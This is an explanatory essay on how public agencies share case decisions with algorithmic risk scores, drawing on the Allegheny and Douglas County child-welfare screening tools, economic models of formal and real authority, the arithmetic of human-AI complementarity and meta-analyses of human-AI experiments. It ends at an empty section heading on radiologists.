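# Dividing decisions between public workers and algorithms, and the role of respect for worker expertise

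## What it means to share a decision with an algorithm

Many public agencies now give the frontline workers who decide individual cases a computer-generated score or recommendation to use alongside their own judgement. Caseworkers, police officers and job-centre clerks all use these decision-support tools, which leave the decision to a person. An agency that adopts one has to settle whether a worker may ignore the tool, who has to approve a departure from it, and who is responsible for the result.

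Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used such a tool on its child-protection hotline since 2016. When a teacher or relative calls to report suspected neglect, a call screener must recommend whether to screen the report in, which sends it to a caseworker for investigation, or screen it out, which closes it. For reports known as general protective service referrals, state law leaves that choice to the county (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). The Allegheny Family Screening Tool adds a risk score from 1 to 20 to the information the screener sees. The score ranks reports by the predicted chance that a judge will order the child removed from home within two years.

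### Who contributes what to a screening decision

*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes how the hotline's staff make decisions, based on observing them at work. The caller makes the allegation and sometimes has a motive for it, since parents in a dispute may report each other repeatedly. The screener asks questions, searches public records and puts together an account of what is happening in the household. In one case the screener knew that a father whose record had apparently raised the score was in jail and had no contact with the child. The score condenses hundreds of items of administrative data that screeners struggle to use systematically on their own, but it includes the current allegation only as a broad category such as "neglect". The supervisor then receives the report, the screener's recommendation and the score,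 and either makes the final decision or sends the report back for more information. An override is any decision that departs from the tool's recommendation, and the county requires an override procedure if the supervisor wants to screen out a report that scores 18 or higher.

People can easily misjudge how much risk a high score represents. Some of the same developers built a similar tool for Douglas County, a wealthy suburb of Denver, Colorado, which introduced it in 2019 alongside a randomised trial. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) report in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* that, during that period, children scoring below 9 had a less than 5 percent chance of placement outside the home within two years, while those with the highest possible score, 20, had a 35 percent chance. About 65 in 100 children with the highest score would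 therefore stay at home.

The scale ranks referrals by predicted risk. In *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County*, Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues (2019) divided the predicted probabilities for the greater Denver area into twenty equal groups, so a score of 20 marks the riskiest 5 percent of referrals in that region. A report that names several children gets the highest score among them. The model uses 460 predictors, mostly the family's past contact with child welfare and public benefits, and doesn't use the caller's allegations.

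The case for using the tool anyway came from the county's own past decisions. When the developers scored old referrals, they found that staff had screened in 46 percent of the children with a score of 1, and that only 0.3 percent of those children went into placement within two years. Staff had screened out more than 40 percent of the children with a score of 20, and 27 percent of that group were later reported again and then placed. These gaps are large, but they judge staff decisions by removal, which is what the tool predicts. A screener has to decide whether a report needs an investigation now. A family can need an investigation and still keep its children, and removal depends partly on the agency's own decisions.

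### Why frontline workers have discretion

Discretion is a worker's freedom to choose among lawful decisions in a case. In the classic account, *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) argued that teachers, police officers and welfare staff in effect make policy, because their separate decisions add up to what the agency does. His examples include judges, who can choose between a suspended sentence and the maximum, and prison guards, who can report inmates for "silent insolence" based on their own view of what counts as a dirty look. Adding rules does not necessarily reduce discretion. Welfare regulations were so long, and changed so often, that staff could only apply them selectively.

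Lipsky gave three reasons why discretion survives attempts to remove it. Some situations are too complicated for written instructions, such as when an officer steps into a hostile encounter. Others require a response to the individual, because the public wants compassion from its agencies as well as impartiality. Discretion also helps maintain the standing of the work by supporting workers' self-regard and clients' belief that their well-being depends on the worker.

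A risk score weakens the argument from complexity, because a statistical model can combine 460 predictors without anyone writing out the rules. It barely weakens the argument from compassion, at least while the model has no access to what the caller said. The argument from standing is awkward because it gives workers a reason to want discretion whether or not they use it well. Lipsky wrote that workers with heavy caseloads fall back on shortcuts, and at worst on favouritism and stereotypes.

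When an agency hands some of its workers' discretion to an algorithm, it helps to ask which part. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021), based on an eight-month study of a child-welfare agency in the American Midwest, divides discretion into professional expertise, value judgements and heuristics, or rules of thumb. A good prediction could replace a rule of thumb about which families are at risk, but it cannot settle whether a risk of 5 percent, or 35 percent, is high enough to justify sending an investigator. Someone always makes that value judgement, whether it is the worker on the case or the official who set a threshold years earlier.

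### Formal and real authority

An organisation chart usually shows who has the right to make a decision, but that person may not control it in practice. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) called the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. A superior with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate. But a superior who knows little about the options will sensibly approve whatever the subordinate proposes, for fear of picking something worse.

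In their model, the superior learns what she needs to know with probability *E*, and the subordinate does with probability *e*. If the superior is informed, she makes the decision. The subordinate has real authority when he is informed and she is not, which happens with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. Too many cases or too little time will lower *E*, which gives the subordinate more real authority without any change in the rules.

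The same thing can happen when a risk score takes the subordinate's place and the supervisor has a long queue of reports. The analogy is limited, because software has no interests of its own, as Aghion and Tirole's subordinate does. Real authority that passes to a score ultimately goes to the people who chose what it predicts and set its thresholds.

### Ways of dividing authority

Advice on request leaves a worker the most discretion, since the worker chooses whether to consult the tool. The worker has formal authority and, nearly always, real authority too. But people tend to ask for advice when they feel unsure, so their confident mistakes go unchecked.

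Where an agency always shows the advice, the worker still has formal authority, but the timing of the advice starts to matter. In Douglas County, most referrals go to a small team of caseworkers with at least one supervisor, who approves the decision. Before the launch, the county debated when the team should see the score. Showing it first could save time and reduce confirmation bias, the habit of looking for support for a view one already holds, but a team that saw a high score might screen the case in without further thought. The county tried both orders over four weeks and chose to reveal the score only after the team had reached a preliminary decision. No score obliges the team to do anything, and the teams seem to have kept real authority too. In transcripts of their meetings, Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the outcome.

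A default goes further, because the recommendation takes effect unless someone objects, and objecting takes extra work, perhaps a written reason or a supervisor's approval. Allegheny's threshold of 18 works this way. The supervisor keeps the formal right to screen the report out but has to write down a rationale, a step the designers added to slow people down and make them reflect. How much real authority shifts to the algorithm depends on how strongly people are discouraged from objecting. A two-line form probably shifts very little, but it could shift a good deal if staff also sense that management is counting their objections, which is one reason the county's override records are worth studying.

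An agency can also sort its cases, so that the tool settles some and people settle others. Both counties do this in part. According to *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union, Allegheny does not use its tool to screen allegations of abuse or severe neglect, which the county must investigate regardless. In Douglas County, the score arrives a day after the call because the state's system matches records overnight, so staff handle emergencies without it. Neither county lets its tool close a case by itself. Full sorting would allow that, for example for every report with a score of 1. Formal authority would then vary from case to case, and real authority would belong largely to whoever decided which cases went to the tool.

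In automatic decision with later review, the system issues a decision and a worker looks at it afterwards, perhaps because someone has complained. The reviewer formally has the final word, but in practice the decision has already taken effect, and the reviewer's *E* will be low unless the agency provides time, the reasons behind the decision and the power to reverse it. People can also decide first, with the algorithm's score determining which of their decisions are reviewed. Douglas County, for example, planned for two managers to look again at reports that a team wanted to close despite a high score.

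### Assistant, arbiter and manager

A more recent classification, in *From Tool to Agent*, draws on workers' accounts. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people in the United States about AI systems they already used at work, and asked who had to answer for each decision as well as who made it.

In health care, they found AI acting as an assistant. Software flagged something on a scan or suggested a diagnosis, and the physician decided and took responsibility. In finance, AI was an arbiter. An automated system approved or refused a loan, and a bank employee had to explain the refusal to the customer without knowing the reasons for it. One loan officer described two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan, and could offer little beyond an apology. Bankers also described bankruptcies that followed a natural disaster or a medical-insurance problem, where they thought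 the system had missed the context and they had few ways to add it. In management, AI acted as a manager. It assigned shifts and work stations, or produced a recommendation that staff expected one another to follow. A recruiting director said that once the recommendation is there, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending."

Sharing a decision with an algorithm involves accountability as well as formal and real authority. Lee and colleagues describe an accountability-authority asymmetry, in which workers answer for outcomes they no longer control. An agency can produce a milder version without automating any decision. Douglas County chose not to show its investigators the scores, to avoid interfering with their clinical judgement, and accepted that some of them might wonder why they had been assigned a mild allegation.

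The typology has two weaknesses. The study interviewed five or six people from each field, and each field matched exactly one role, so it cannot separate the effect of being an arbiter's messenger from the effect of working in a bank. The roles also describe positions in a workflow, so the same software can have more than one role. Lee and colleagues count a recommendation system as a manager when the workplace expects people to follow it and requires them to justify any departure. By that test, the Allegheny tool is an assistant when it gives a score of 17 and a manager when it gives a score of 18.

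### Organisational culture in observable terms

Two agencies could buy the same software and write the same override rule, yet end up with different people in control. What differs is usually called organisational culture, meaning shared expectations about whose judgement counts, what staff may question and who takes the blame for errors. Saxena and colleagues note that culture often mediates workers' personal values, enough to produce significantly different results than those values would alone. Because the term is loose enough to explain almost anything, it needs to be tied to things an outsider could check.

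Outsiders can check what management counts. In Allegheny, Kawakami and colleagues report, an internal analytics team held monthly meetings on how often staff overrode the high-score rule. An agency could also count how often staff followed a score that turned out to be wrong. Outsiders can check whether written reasons are required only from workers who depart from the tool, or also from those who follow it. They can check whether anyone replies when a worker reports that a score looks mistaken, and whether the tool ever changes. Allegheny added the broad categories of allegation to its model in 2018 because workers wanted them. Outsiders can also check what workers know about the score. Allegheny published documentation on the web but deliberately gave its own screeners little information about the model, to stop them from gaming the inputs. Douglas County had caseworkers rehearse with real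 past referrals before it decided where the score should enter their meetings.

Each of these signs is ambiguous. For example, an agency might count overrides to learn from its staff or to pressure them. But all of the signs can be observed before anyone knows how the decisions turned out, which is necessary for testing whether respect improves results. If a culture of respect meant whatever successful agencies have, that claim could never be proved wrong.

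Sharing decisions with an algorithm raises two main questions. The first is whether roles should be divided according to who is more accurate, who has information the other lacks, or who has to answer to the family. The second is whether respect for workers' expertise changes the results, so that the same tool under the same rules leads to better decisions in an agency that takes its staff seriously. The effect of respect is much harder to test, because an agency that treats its workers well may also pay them better, keep experienced people longer and choose its software more carefully, and any of these could improve its decisions on its own.

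## Theory: when sharing a decision helps

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts and nine co-authors tried to work out how air traffic control should divide tasks between people and machines. Their report listed eleven statements comparing the two, which de Winter and Dodou (2011) reprint in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. People appeared to be better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from examples to general rules, and exercising judgement. Machines appeared to be better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it, calculating and deducing, and doing many things at once. A designer who took the list literally would give each task to whichever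 does it better.

Some of those comparisons have since reversed. The developers of Allegheny County's screening tool fitted it to past cases, which is a form of reasoning from examples. Fitts and his co-authors allowed for this when they wrote that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future".

Updating the list would not answer the objection that Dekker and Woods (2002) raised in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (the list's nickname is "men are better at, machines are better at"). They argued that automating one part of the work also changes the rest, because automation "transforms human practice and forces people to adapt their skills and routines". A screener who gets a score with every call may ask the caller fewer or different questions, and may gradually stop reading old case files. Bainbridge (1983) had already argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial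 process can add to the problems with its human operators, whom designers typically leave in charge of abnormal conditions.

De Winter and Dodou defend the list. They point out that the 1951 report itself warned that pilots who relied on the autopilot might lose their skill at flying by hand. They also complain that the critics' alternative, designing people and machines as a team, gives no explicit answer on whether to automate a given task. That complaint is fair, because an agency considering buying a risk score has to compare it with its staff somehow. But if introducing the tool changes what the staff are good at, the comparison will go out of date.

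### Eight patterns of right and wrong

Two parties with similar averages can make quite different mistakes, so averages are also a poor basis for the comparison. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) build their theory on this point in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* They start with a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, such as whether a scan shows a fracture. A person and a tool each answer it, and someone combines the two answers into a final decision. The two answers and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight patterns.

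Suppose that a worker and a tool separately judge the same 1,000 cases. The worker is right in 700 and the tool in 750. Both are right in 550, only the worker in 150, only the tool in 200, and neither in 100. The table shows how the final decisions might turn out. A corrective override replaces a wrong recommendation with a right decision, and a harmful override does the reverse.

| Worker | Tool | Final decision | What happened | Cases |
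|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | Both agree and are right | 550 |
| right | right | wrong | The worker drops a shared right answer | 0 |
| right | wrong | right | Corrective override | 120 |
| right | wrong | wrong | The worker follows bad advice | 30 |
| wrong | right | right | The worker accepts good advice | 140 |
| wrong | right | wrong | Harmful override | 60 |
| wrong | wrong | right | The worker drops a shared wrong answer | 0 |
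| wrong | wrong | wrong | Nobody catches the error | 100 |

Synergy means that the pair is right more often than either the worker or the tool alone. Augmentation requires only that the pair be right more often than the worker alone. Here the pair is right in 810 cases, so it achieves both. The most it could get right is 900, because the worker and the tool are both wrong in the other 100 cases.

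The figure of 810 is the tool's 750 plus 120 corrective overrides minus 60 harmful ones. It is also the worker's 700 plus the 140 times he accepted good advice minus the 30 times he followed bad advice. Campagner and colleagues' main theorem generalises these sums. If the pair keeps every answer on which its members agree, its results differ from the tool's only through overrides. It therefore beats the tool exactly when corrective overrides outnumber harmful ones, a condition they call human correction. It beats the worker exactly when he accepts good advice more often than he follows bad advice, which they call algorithmic correction. Together the two conditions are necessary and sufficient for synergy. If the tool is more accurate than the worker, as it is here, human correction is enough, because a pair that beats the tool must also beat the worker.

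A pair may also reject an answer that both members gave, as when a worker takes a second look and doubts a diagnosis that the tool has just confirmed. Both margins then have to be larger than the net loss from these rejections, which is the shared right answers rejected minus the shared wrong answers rejected.

Human correction is hard to achieve because the worker has to choose his overrides well. He and the tool disagree in 350 cases, and the tool is right in 200 of them. If he overrode the tool at every disagreement, he would make 150 corrective and 200 harmful overrides and be back at his own 700 correct decisions. To improve on the tool, he needs more than half of his overrides to be right, although his own answer is right in only 43 percent of the disagreements. In the example, two out of three of his overrides are right.

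### What each error costs

These sums give every error the same weight, but errors in public services are rarely equally bad. A needless investigation frightens a family and takes up a caseworker's time, while wrongly closing a report can leave a child in danger. So overrides help overall only if the corrective ones prevent more total harm than the harmful ones cause.

Suppose that all 120 corrective overrides spare a family a needless investigation, and that all 60 harmful ones close a report about a child in danger. If missing such a child is more than twice as bad as a needless investigation, the overrides do more harm than good, even though they raise the number of right decisions from 750 to 810. If instead the corrective overrides caught children in danger and the harmful ones led to needless investigations, an agency might want its screeners to keep overriding even if most of their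 overrides were wrong. The success rate of overrides is therefore of little use until someone has decided how much worse one error is than the other.

The same goes for simple rules for combining two opinions. An agency could investigate only when both the worker and the tool flag a risk, or when either does. Campagner and colleagues note that requiring both can improve accuracy when the problem is rare, because it cuts false alarms, and that accepting either can improve it when the problem is common. Serious harm to children is rare among hotline reports, which would favour requiring both if only accuracy mattered. An agency most concerned about missing a child at risk might still accept either.

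*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) lists other things that synergy leaves out. Two poor judges can achieve it by being slightly less bad together than either is alone. An overall gain can hide a loss for one group of people, and it may be too small to justify the extra staff time. Nobody can measure synergy until the right answers are known, so a worker cannot use it to decide whether to trust the tool on the current case. Ferrario and colleagues would weigh a record of synergy alongside other evidence that a way of working is reliable, which seems about right for a public agency.

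### The dominance trap

Campagner and colleagues checked their conditions against seven clinical studies. In each study, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw a tool's output, and then gave a final answer. The tool was simulated in five of the studies. Three of the seven studies showed synergy. In the other four, the tool was more accurate than the clinicians, and harmful overrides outnumbered corrective ones. Campagner and colleagues call this a dominance trap. In their interpretation, a tool with a strong advantage can prevent synergy by making people less ready to correct it.

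Their own counts better fit a different explanation, that clinicians too often rejected good advice. In a study of knee scans, the 12 radiologists were right 76 percent of the time before they saw the tool's advice and 77 percent afterwards, while the tool was right 80 percent of the time. When a radiologist was right and the tool was wrong, the radiologist kept the right answer in 202 of 223 judgements, so the radiologists rarely gave in to bad advice. But when a radiologist was wrong and the tool was right, the radiologist kept the wrong answer in 238 of 284 judgements. The pattern was similar in the other three failures, where clinicians kept about 85 percent of the right answers that the tool contradicted and between 59 and 66 percent of the wrong ones.

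These clinicians were not deferring too much. The better a tool is, the more often it is right when a clinician disagrees with it, so overriding it at the same rate does more harm. That is still a problem, but the solution is to override more selectively. Urging clinicians to correct the tool more often would probably have made their results worse.

Asking people for their own judgement before showing them the tool's may have contributed to the failures. Campagner and colleagues recommend this order, which Douglas County uses, so that people don't simply copy the machine. But someone who has already committed to an answer may find it harder to give up. The seven studies can't show whether the order mattered, because all of them used the same one. They also can't show that a strong tool causes the failures, because none varied the tool's strength while holding the rest constant. In all three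 successes, though, the clinicians had been at least slightly more accurate than the tool to begin with.

### Why overall accuracy is not enough

An agency may know only that its tool is right 75 percent of the time and its workers 70 percent. With nothing else to go on, it could let the tool win every disagreement and get 750 cases right. It could also toss a coin, which gives 550 plus half of 350, or 725. That is better than the worker and worse than the tool. More generally, if the agency follows the tool in a randomly chosen share *p* of disagreements, the number of right decisions is

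550 + 200*p* + 150(1 − *p*) = 700 + 50*p*,

which never exceeds 750. A rule that uses only overall accuracy has no way to tell one disagreement from another, so its result lands somewhere between the two parties.

In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved that taking each party's confidence into account does not guarantee an improvement either. They assumed that both parties state calibrated probabilities, meaning that of all the cases a party puts at 90 percent, 90 percent turn out positive. Any fixed rule that converts the two probabilities into a yes or a no will in some situation do worse than the *less* accurate party, unless the rule practically always follows the same party.

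A made-up set of fifteen reports shows how this can happen. A worker and a tool each estimate the chance that a family needs an investigation. Both put nine reports at 90 percent, and all nine families need one. On the tenth report, the worker's estimate is 90 percent and the tool's is 40. On the eleventh, the estimates are reversed. Neither of these families needs an investigation. Both put the last four reports at 40 percent, and two of those families need one. The worker and the tool are each perfectly calibrated, since nine of the ten families each puts at 90 percent need an investigation, as do two of the five each puts at 40 percent. Each alone classifies 12 of the 15 reports correctly. Following whichever is more confident gets only 11 right, because the more confident one is wrong in both disagreements. Averaging the two estimates also gets 11 right.

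A party's estimate of 90 percent stops being trustworthy once the other party disagrees, and its own track record would not reveal this. The theorem rules out only a guarantee, so rules like these may still work well in a particular office. To find out, the office would need a record of what both parties said about the same cases and how those cases ended. Peng and colleagues note that most experiments on human-AI decisions have not found synergy. Their theorem suggests that human bias is only part of the reason, since even unbiased and well-calibrated people would have trouble combining their views with a tool's.

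### Broken legs

The theorem has one exception. It is always safe to follow a calibrated party that is completely certain, because no further information could change the answer. One party can therefore make the decisions while the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes.

In a broken-leg case, a person knows a decisive fact that a formula lacks. The name comes from a classic example that the psychologist Paul Meehl described in 1954. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, as he usually does, but someone who knows him knows that he has just broken his leg. The Allegheny screener who knew that the father behind a high score was in jail was dealing with such a case.

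Broken-leg cases, in which a worker knows a decisive fact that the tool lacks, are a good but narrow reason to let workers override it. Meehl thought that such cases were relatively uncommon and that formulas generally outperformed clinicians. Workers can also easily mistake a weak cue for a decisive fact. A mother's sincere tone on the phone may feel decisive to a screener but predict very little. In Campagner and colleagues' terms, overrides help only if workers spot real exceptions more often than they invent them.

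How much a worker can add also depends on how often the worker and the tool are wrong in the same cases. If the worker were wrong in every case in which the tool was wrong, the pair could get at most 750 of the example's 1,000 cases right, and even perfect overriding could not produce synergy. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in about 75 cases (30 percent of 25 percent). In the example both are wrong in 100, so their errors overlap a little more than they would by chance.

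Overlap is especially awkward when nobody is sure how good the tool is, as in an agency's first months with a new one. Byun and Wilder (2026) study this situation in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*. They treat each party's judgement as the truth plus some error, and ask when a person can use a tool and be sure of gaining on average, whatever the tool's quality turns out to be within a plausible range. If the tool has at least some minimum link to the truth, and its errors tend to run opposite to the person's, there is always a cautious way to benefit. The person moves slightly in the direction of whatever the tool's prediction adds to their own. If the errors overlap, a guaranteed gain requires

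γ < δ × (the share of variation in the person's judgements that is error).

Here γ is the largest covariance between the person's errors and the tool's that the person considers possible, and δ is the smallest covariance between the tool's output and the truth. The more the errors overlap, the more accurate the tool must be, or the less accurate the person, for the tool to help. When the overlap is large, the argument for using the tool starts to look like an argument for replacing the person.

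Byun and Wilder compared people with large language models on forecasting and social-science questions and found that their errors overlapped. Telling the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the overlap but did not reliably remove it. A risk score built from administrative records may share fewer errors with a screener who has just spoken to the caller than with one who mostly reads the same records.

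### Sending whole cases to one party

An agency could also send each case to whichever party is better at that kind of case, instead of combining their judgements. Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 cases involve families with long records, and that the tool is right in 480 of these and the worker in 390. In the other 400, where records are thin, the tool is right in 270 and the worker in 310. The totals are still 750 for the tool and 700 for the worker. Sending the long records to the tool and the thin ones to the worker gives 480 + 310 = 790 right decisions, which is synergy without anyone overriding a decision.

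Learning to defer is the machine-learning version of this idea. Developers train a system both to make predictions and to recognise the cases it should pass to a person. Campagner and colleagues trace the approach to work by David Madras and co-authors in 2018. They add that later researchers found achieving synergy this way to be computationally infeasible in general, so designers usually have to settle for a reasonable division of cases instead of the best one.

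Getting the data is probably a bigger obstacle for a public agency. Training such a system requires cases where the agency knows the worker's own judgement, the tool's prediction and the outcome. Most agencies record only the final decision, which the score may already have influenced. Douglas County's practice of reaching a preliminary decision before revealing the score would produce the right kind of record if someone wrote that decision down.

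Unlike overrides, deferral also means that only one party looks at each case, so no worker would notice a broken leg in a family with a long record. Dekker and Woods's objection to the Fitts list applies here too. Workers who see only thin files will lose practice with long ones, and the figure of 390 that justified the division will gradually go out of date.

### Authority and the effort to find things out

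The arithmetic above is based on a fixed level of worker knowledge, but in economic models of authority, how much a worker knows depends on who gets to decide, because finding things out takes effort.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate chooses how hard to work at learning the facts, which sets *e*, his chance of being informed (*E* is the superior's). He gains *b*, perhaps in satisfaction or reputation, when his preferred option goes ahead, and only a fraction β of that when the superior's does. If the superior has formal authority, the subordinate's findings matter only when she is uninformed, so learning the facts is worth (1 − *E*)*b* to him. If he has formal authority, his findings always matter, but without them he would still have received β*b* whenever an informed superior made a suggestion, so learning the facts is worth (1 − β*E*)*b*. Since β is at most 1, learning the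 facts is worth at least as much to him when he has formal authority as when the superior does.

Giving someone the right to decide therefore makes them work harder to decide well, but their superior loses control over the choices on which the two disagree.

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model by replacing the superior's own investigation with a tool that requires no effort and identifies the organisation's best option with probability *E*. If the tool has authority, the organisation follows the tool's choice whenever it identifies the best option, and the worker's choice otherwise. If the worker has authority, he follows his own findings when he has any and otherwise accepts the tool's recommendation.

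A numerical example shows what difference this makes. Suppose the tool identifies the best option half the time (*E* = 0.5), and the worker's preferred option is worth 95 percent as much to the organisation as the option the organisation likes best (α = 0.95). Suppose also that β is 0.3, *b* is 0.5 and the cost of effort is *e*²/2, so the worker's best choice of *e* equals the value to him of learning the facts.

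- If the tool decides, *e* = (1 − 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.25. The organisation gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.95, or about 0.62.
- If the worker decides, *e* = (1 − 0.3 × 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.425. The organisation gets 0.425 × 0.95 + 0.575 × 0.5, or about 0.69.

So the organisation does better by leaving the decision with the worker, although he finds the answer less often than the tool does (42.5 percent of the time against 50) and wants something slightly different. The advantage comes entirely from his extra effort. If he had worked equally hard under both arrangements, with *e* at 0.25, letting the tool decide would have been very slightly better. Athey and colleagues warn that workers may "fall asleep at the wheel" because the tool makes most of the choices.

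The result depends heavily on how closely the worker's aims match the organisation's. In general, when α is greater than *E*, the tool should decide if

(1 − *E*) / (1 − *E*/α) ≥ (effort when the worker decides) / (effort when the tool decides).

With the numbers above, this happens once α falls below about 0.71. If *E* is at least α, the tool should always decide, no matter how hard the worker would have tried. So as tools improve, this argument for human authority applies to fewer decisions. It holds longest where staff and the agency want nearly the same thing.

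The model also implies that an organisation may sometimes gain by deliberately using a worse tool, or one whose recommendations the worker dislikes, because a better tool makes the worker try less. A firm might consider this, but a child-protection agency would find it hard to tell a family that it had kept its predictions poor so that staff would stay alert.

### What this implies for a culture that values expertise

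In these models, the worker makes an effort because he expects his findings to change the outcome, not because he has the formal right to decide. He can have that right without much influence. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support, points out that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. A screener with only formal sign-off has little reason to investigate further, even if the procedure manual allows him to override the system.

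Aghion and Tirole come closest to a theory of respect in a short passage on reputation. A superior who works with many subordinates over time can become known for overruling them only when their choice would do serious damage. She lets smaller disagreements go, even when she knows a better option, because overruling subordinates whenever she could would discourage them from gathering information. A superior who faced only one decision could not credibly promise this restraint. In an agency, such a reputation would be part of the culture. Two offices could have the same tool and override rule, but workers in one would investigate more thoroughly because they had seen managers act on their colleagues' findings.

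Respect may also affect what information workers pass on. In the same model, a subordinate can choose whether to share information that would help the superior investigate. He withholds it when β is smaller than *e*, because he then expects to gain more from getting his own way than from having a well-informed superior. Similarly, a caseworker has a reason to write shorter notes if she expects managers to use them mainly to overrule her.

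This supports the claim that valuing workers' expertise improves decisions, but only when it helps them judge when to override the tool. Encouraging workers to trust themselves will lead them to override more often without making them better informed. If the worker in the 1,000-case example went from 180 overrides to 300, of which 140 were corrective and 160 harmful, the pair would fall from 810 right decisions to 730, fewer than the tool would make alone. Campagner and colleagues argue that overriding well depends on knowing when one's own judgement is reliable, and they suggest training staff on examples of the tool's errors. An agency could also tell workers how their past overrides turned out, which, according to the theory, would help more than praise.

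The authority models leave out confident mistakes. Aghion and Tirole explicitly set aside differences in competence. In both models, a person who investigates either learns the truth or learns nothing and knows it, so harmful overrides can occur only when the worker wants something different from the organisation. The models show why authority might lead workers to gather more information, but not whether they would interpret it correctly.

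They also assume that the worker cares about the result, since someone with no stake in it (*b* = 0) makes no effort under any arrangement. His aims must be close to the agency's, which would not be true of overloaded staff who show the favouritism and stereotyping that Lipsky saw. His effort must also be able to turn up something useful in the time available, which is doubtful for a screener with a long queue of calls. Little research has tested whether these conditions hold. Espinal Maya (2026) reviewed 120 papers for *From Automation to Augmentation*, a working paper on organising workplaces around AI, and found only 14 with direct evidence on who holds the authority to decide.

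## Laboratory experiments on people and AI deciding together

Few experiments vary who has the authority to decide. But hundreds have compared people's performance on a task with and without AI, and some of these also measured how well the AI did by itself. Those that measured all three are the most direct test of synergy, which means that people and AI together do better than either does alone. On average they don't achieve it, although people usually do better with AI than without it.

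### Two meta-analyses

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured each effect with Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. People working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

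The average combines two opposite results. In experiments where people were better than the AI, the pair did better than either alone (g = 0.46). In experiments where the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54), but still much better than people alone (g = 0.74).

In one set of experiments, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. With the same interface and an equally accurate AI, people identifying birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but people may also notice things in a photograph of a bird that the AI misses, and have nothing comparable to add about a hotel review.

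Which of the two averages matters to an agency depends on whether it could let the tool decide alone. If the law or public opinion rules that out, the agency is choosing between staff with the tool and staff without it, so the encouraging average is the relevant one. That average may be somewhat inflated, because the 2024 analysis found signs that researchers were more likely to publish experiments in which AI helped people.

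The successor, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted the figures, and they will repeat the process as new studies appear. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Augmentation was 0.53 and synergy was −0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes allowed the synergy comparison, because most of the experiments did not test the AI alone.

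Experiments in which people and AI handled different subtasks had better results on both measures. The 2024 analysis had found weak evidence of the same pattern. Over 95 percent of the systems in that analysis had a person make the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and only three experiments assigned separate subtasks in advance. Those three had positive average synergy (0.22), but with so few experiments the true figure could easily have been negative. On a child-protection hotline, dividing subtasks might mean that software summarises a family's records while the screener assesses the call, instead of both judging the whole report.

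It would be a mistake to redesign a hotline on this evidence alone.

The comparisons between kinds of experiment were exploratory, and Vaccaro and colleagues did not correct for the number they made, so some differences will have appeared by chance. Experiments that divided the work may also have differed from the rest in other ways. Results varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace. An AI agent extracted the data, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves. A second agent from a different developer found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in another 30, but the researchers still call for larger independent audits.

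*AutoAnalysis* also excluded simple predictive models, so a risk score like Allegheny's would not have qualified. The older meta-analysis matches such tools more closely. About 85 percent of its effect sizes came from tasks where people chose among fixed options, as a screener does, and synergy on those tasks averaged −0.27.

### Conversation and one-way advice

Some experiments do find synergy. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people managing stock with a language model's help outperformed both people alone and the model alone, beating the better of the two by about 10 percent. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), Riedl and Weidmann analysed 667 people's answers to questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. People working alone got 55.5 percent right. Discussing the questions with GPT-4o raised their score by an estimated 24 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B raised it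 by an estimated 16 points, although it scored only 39 percent by itself. People improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they were not just copying its answers.

Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to 1,621 people who had received fixed AI advice with explanations but could not reply to it. On every question the AI got wrong, people with advice did worse than people without it. Nearly all the gains came from accepting the AI's answer when it was right.

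A risk score is one-way advice, so a screener cannot ask whether it accounts for the father being in jail. The comparison between the two datasets is suggestive at best, since the tasks and the AI systems also differed, but it is a reason not to expect a risk score to bring the benefits of a conversation. Riedl and Weidmann also found that the people who did best alone did not always do best with AI, so an agency that picks its most experienced screeners to work with a new tool may not be picking the people who will use it best.

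### Radiologists with and without AI

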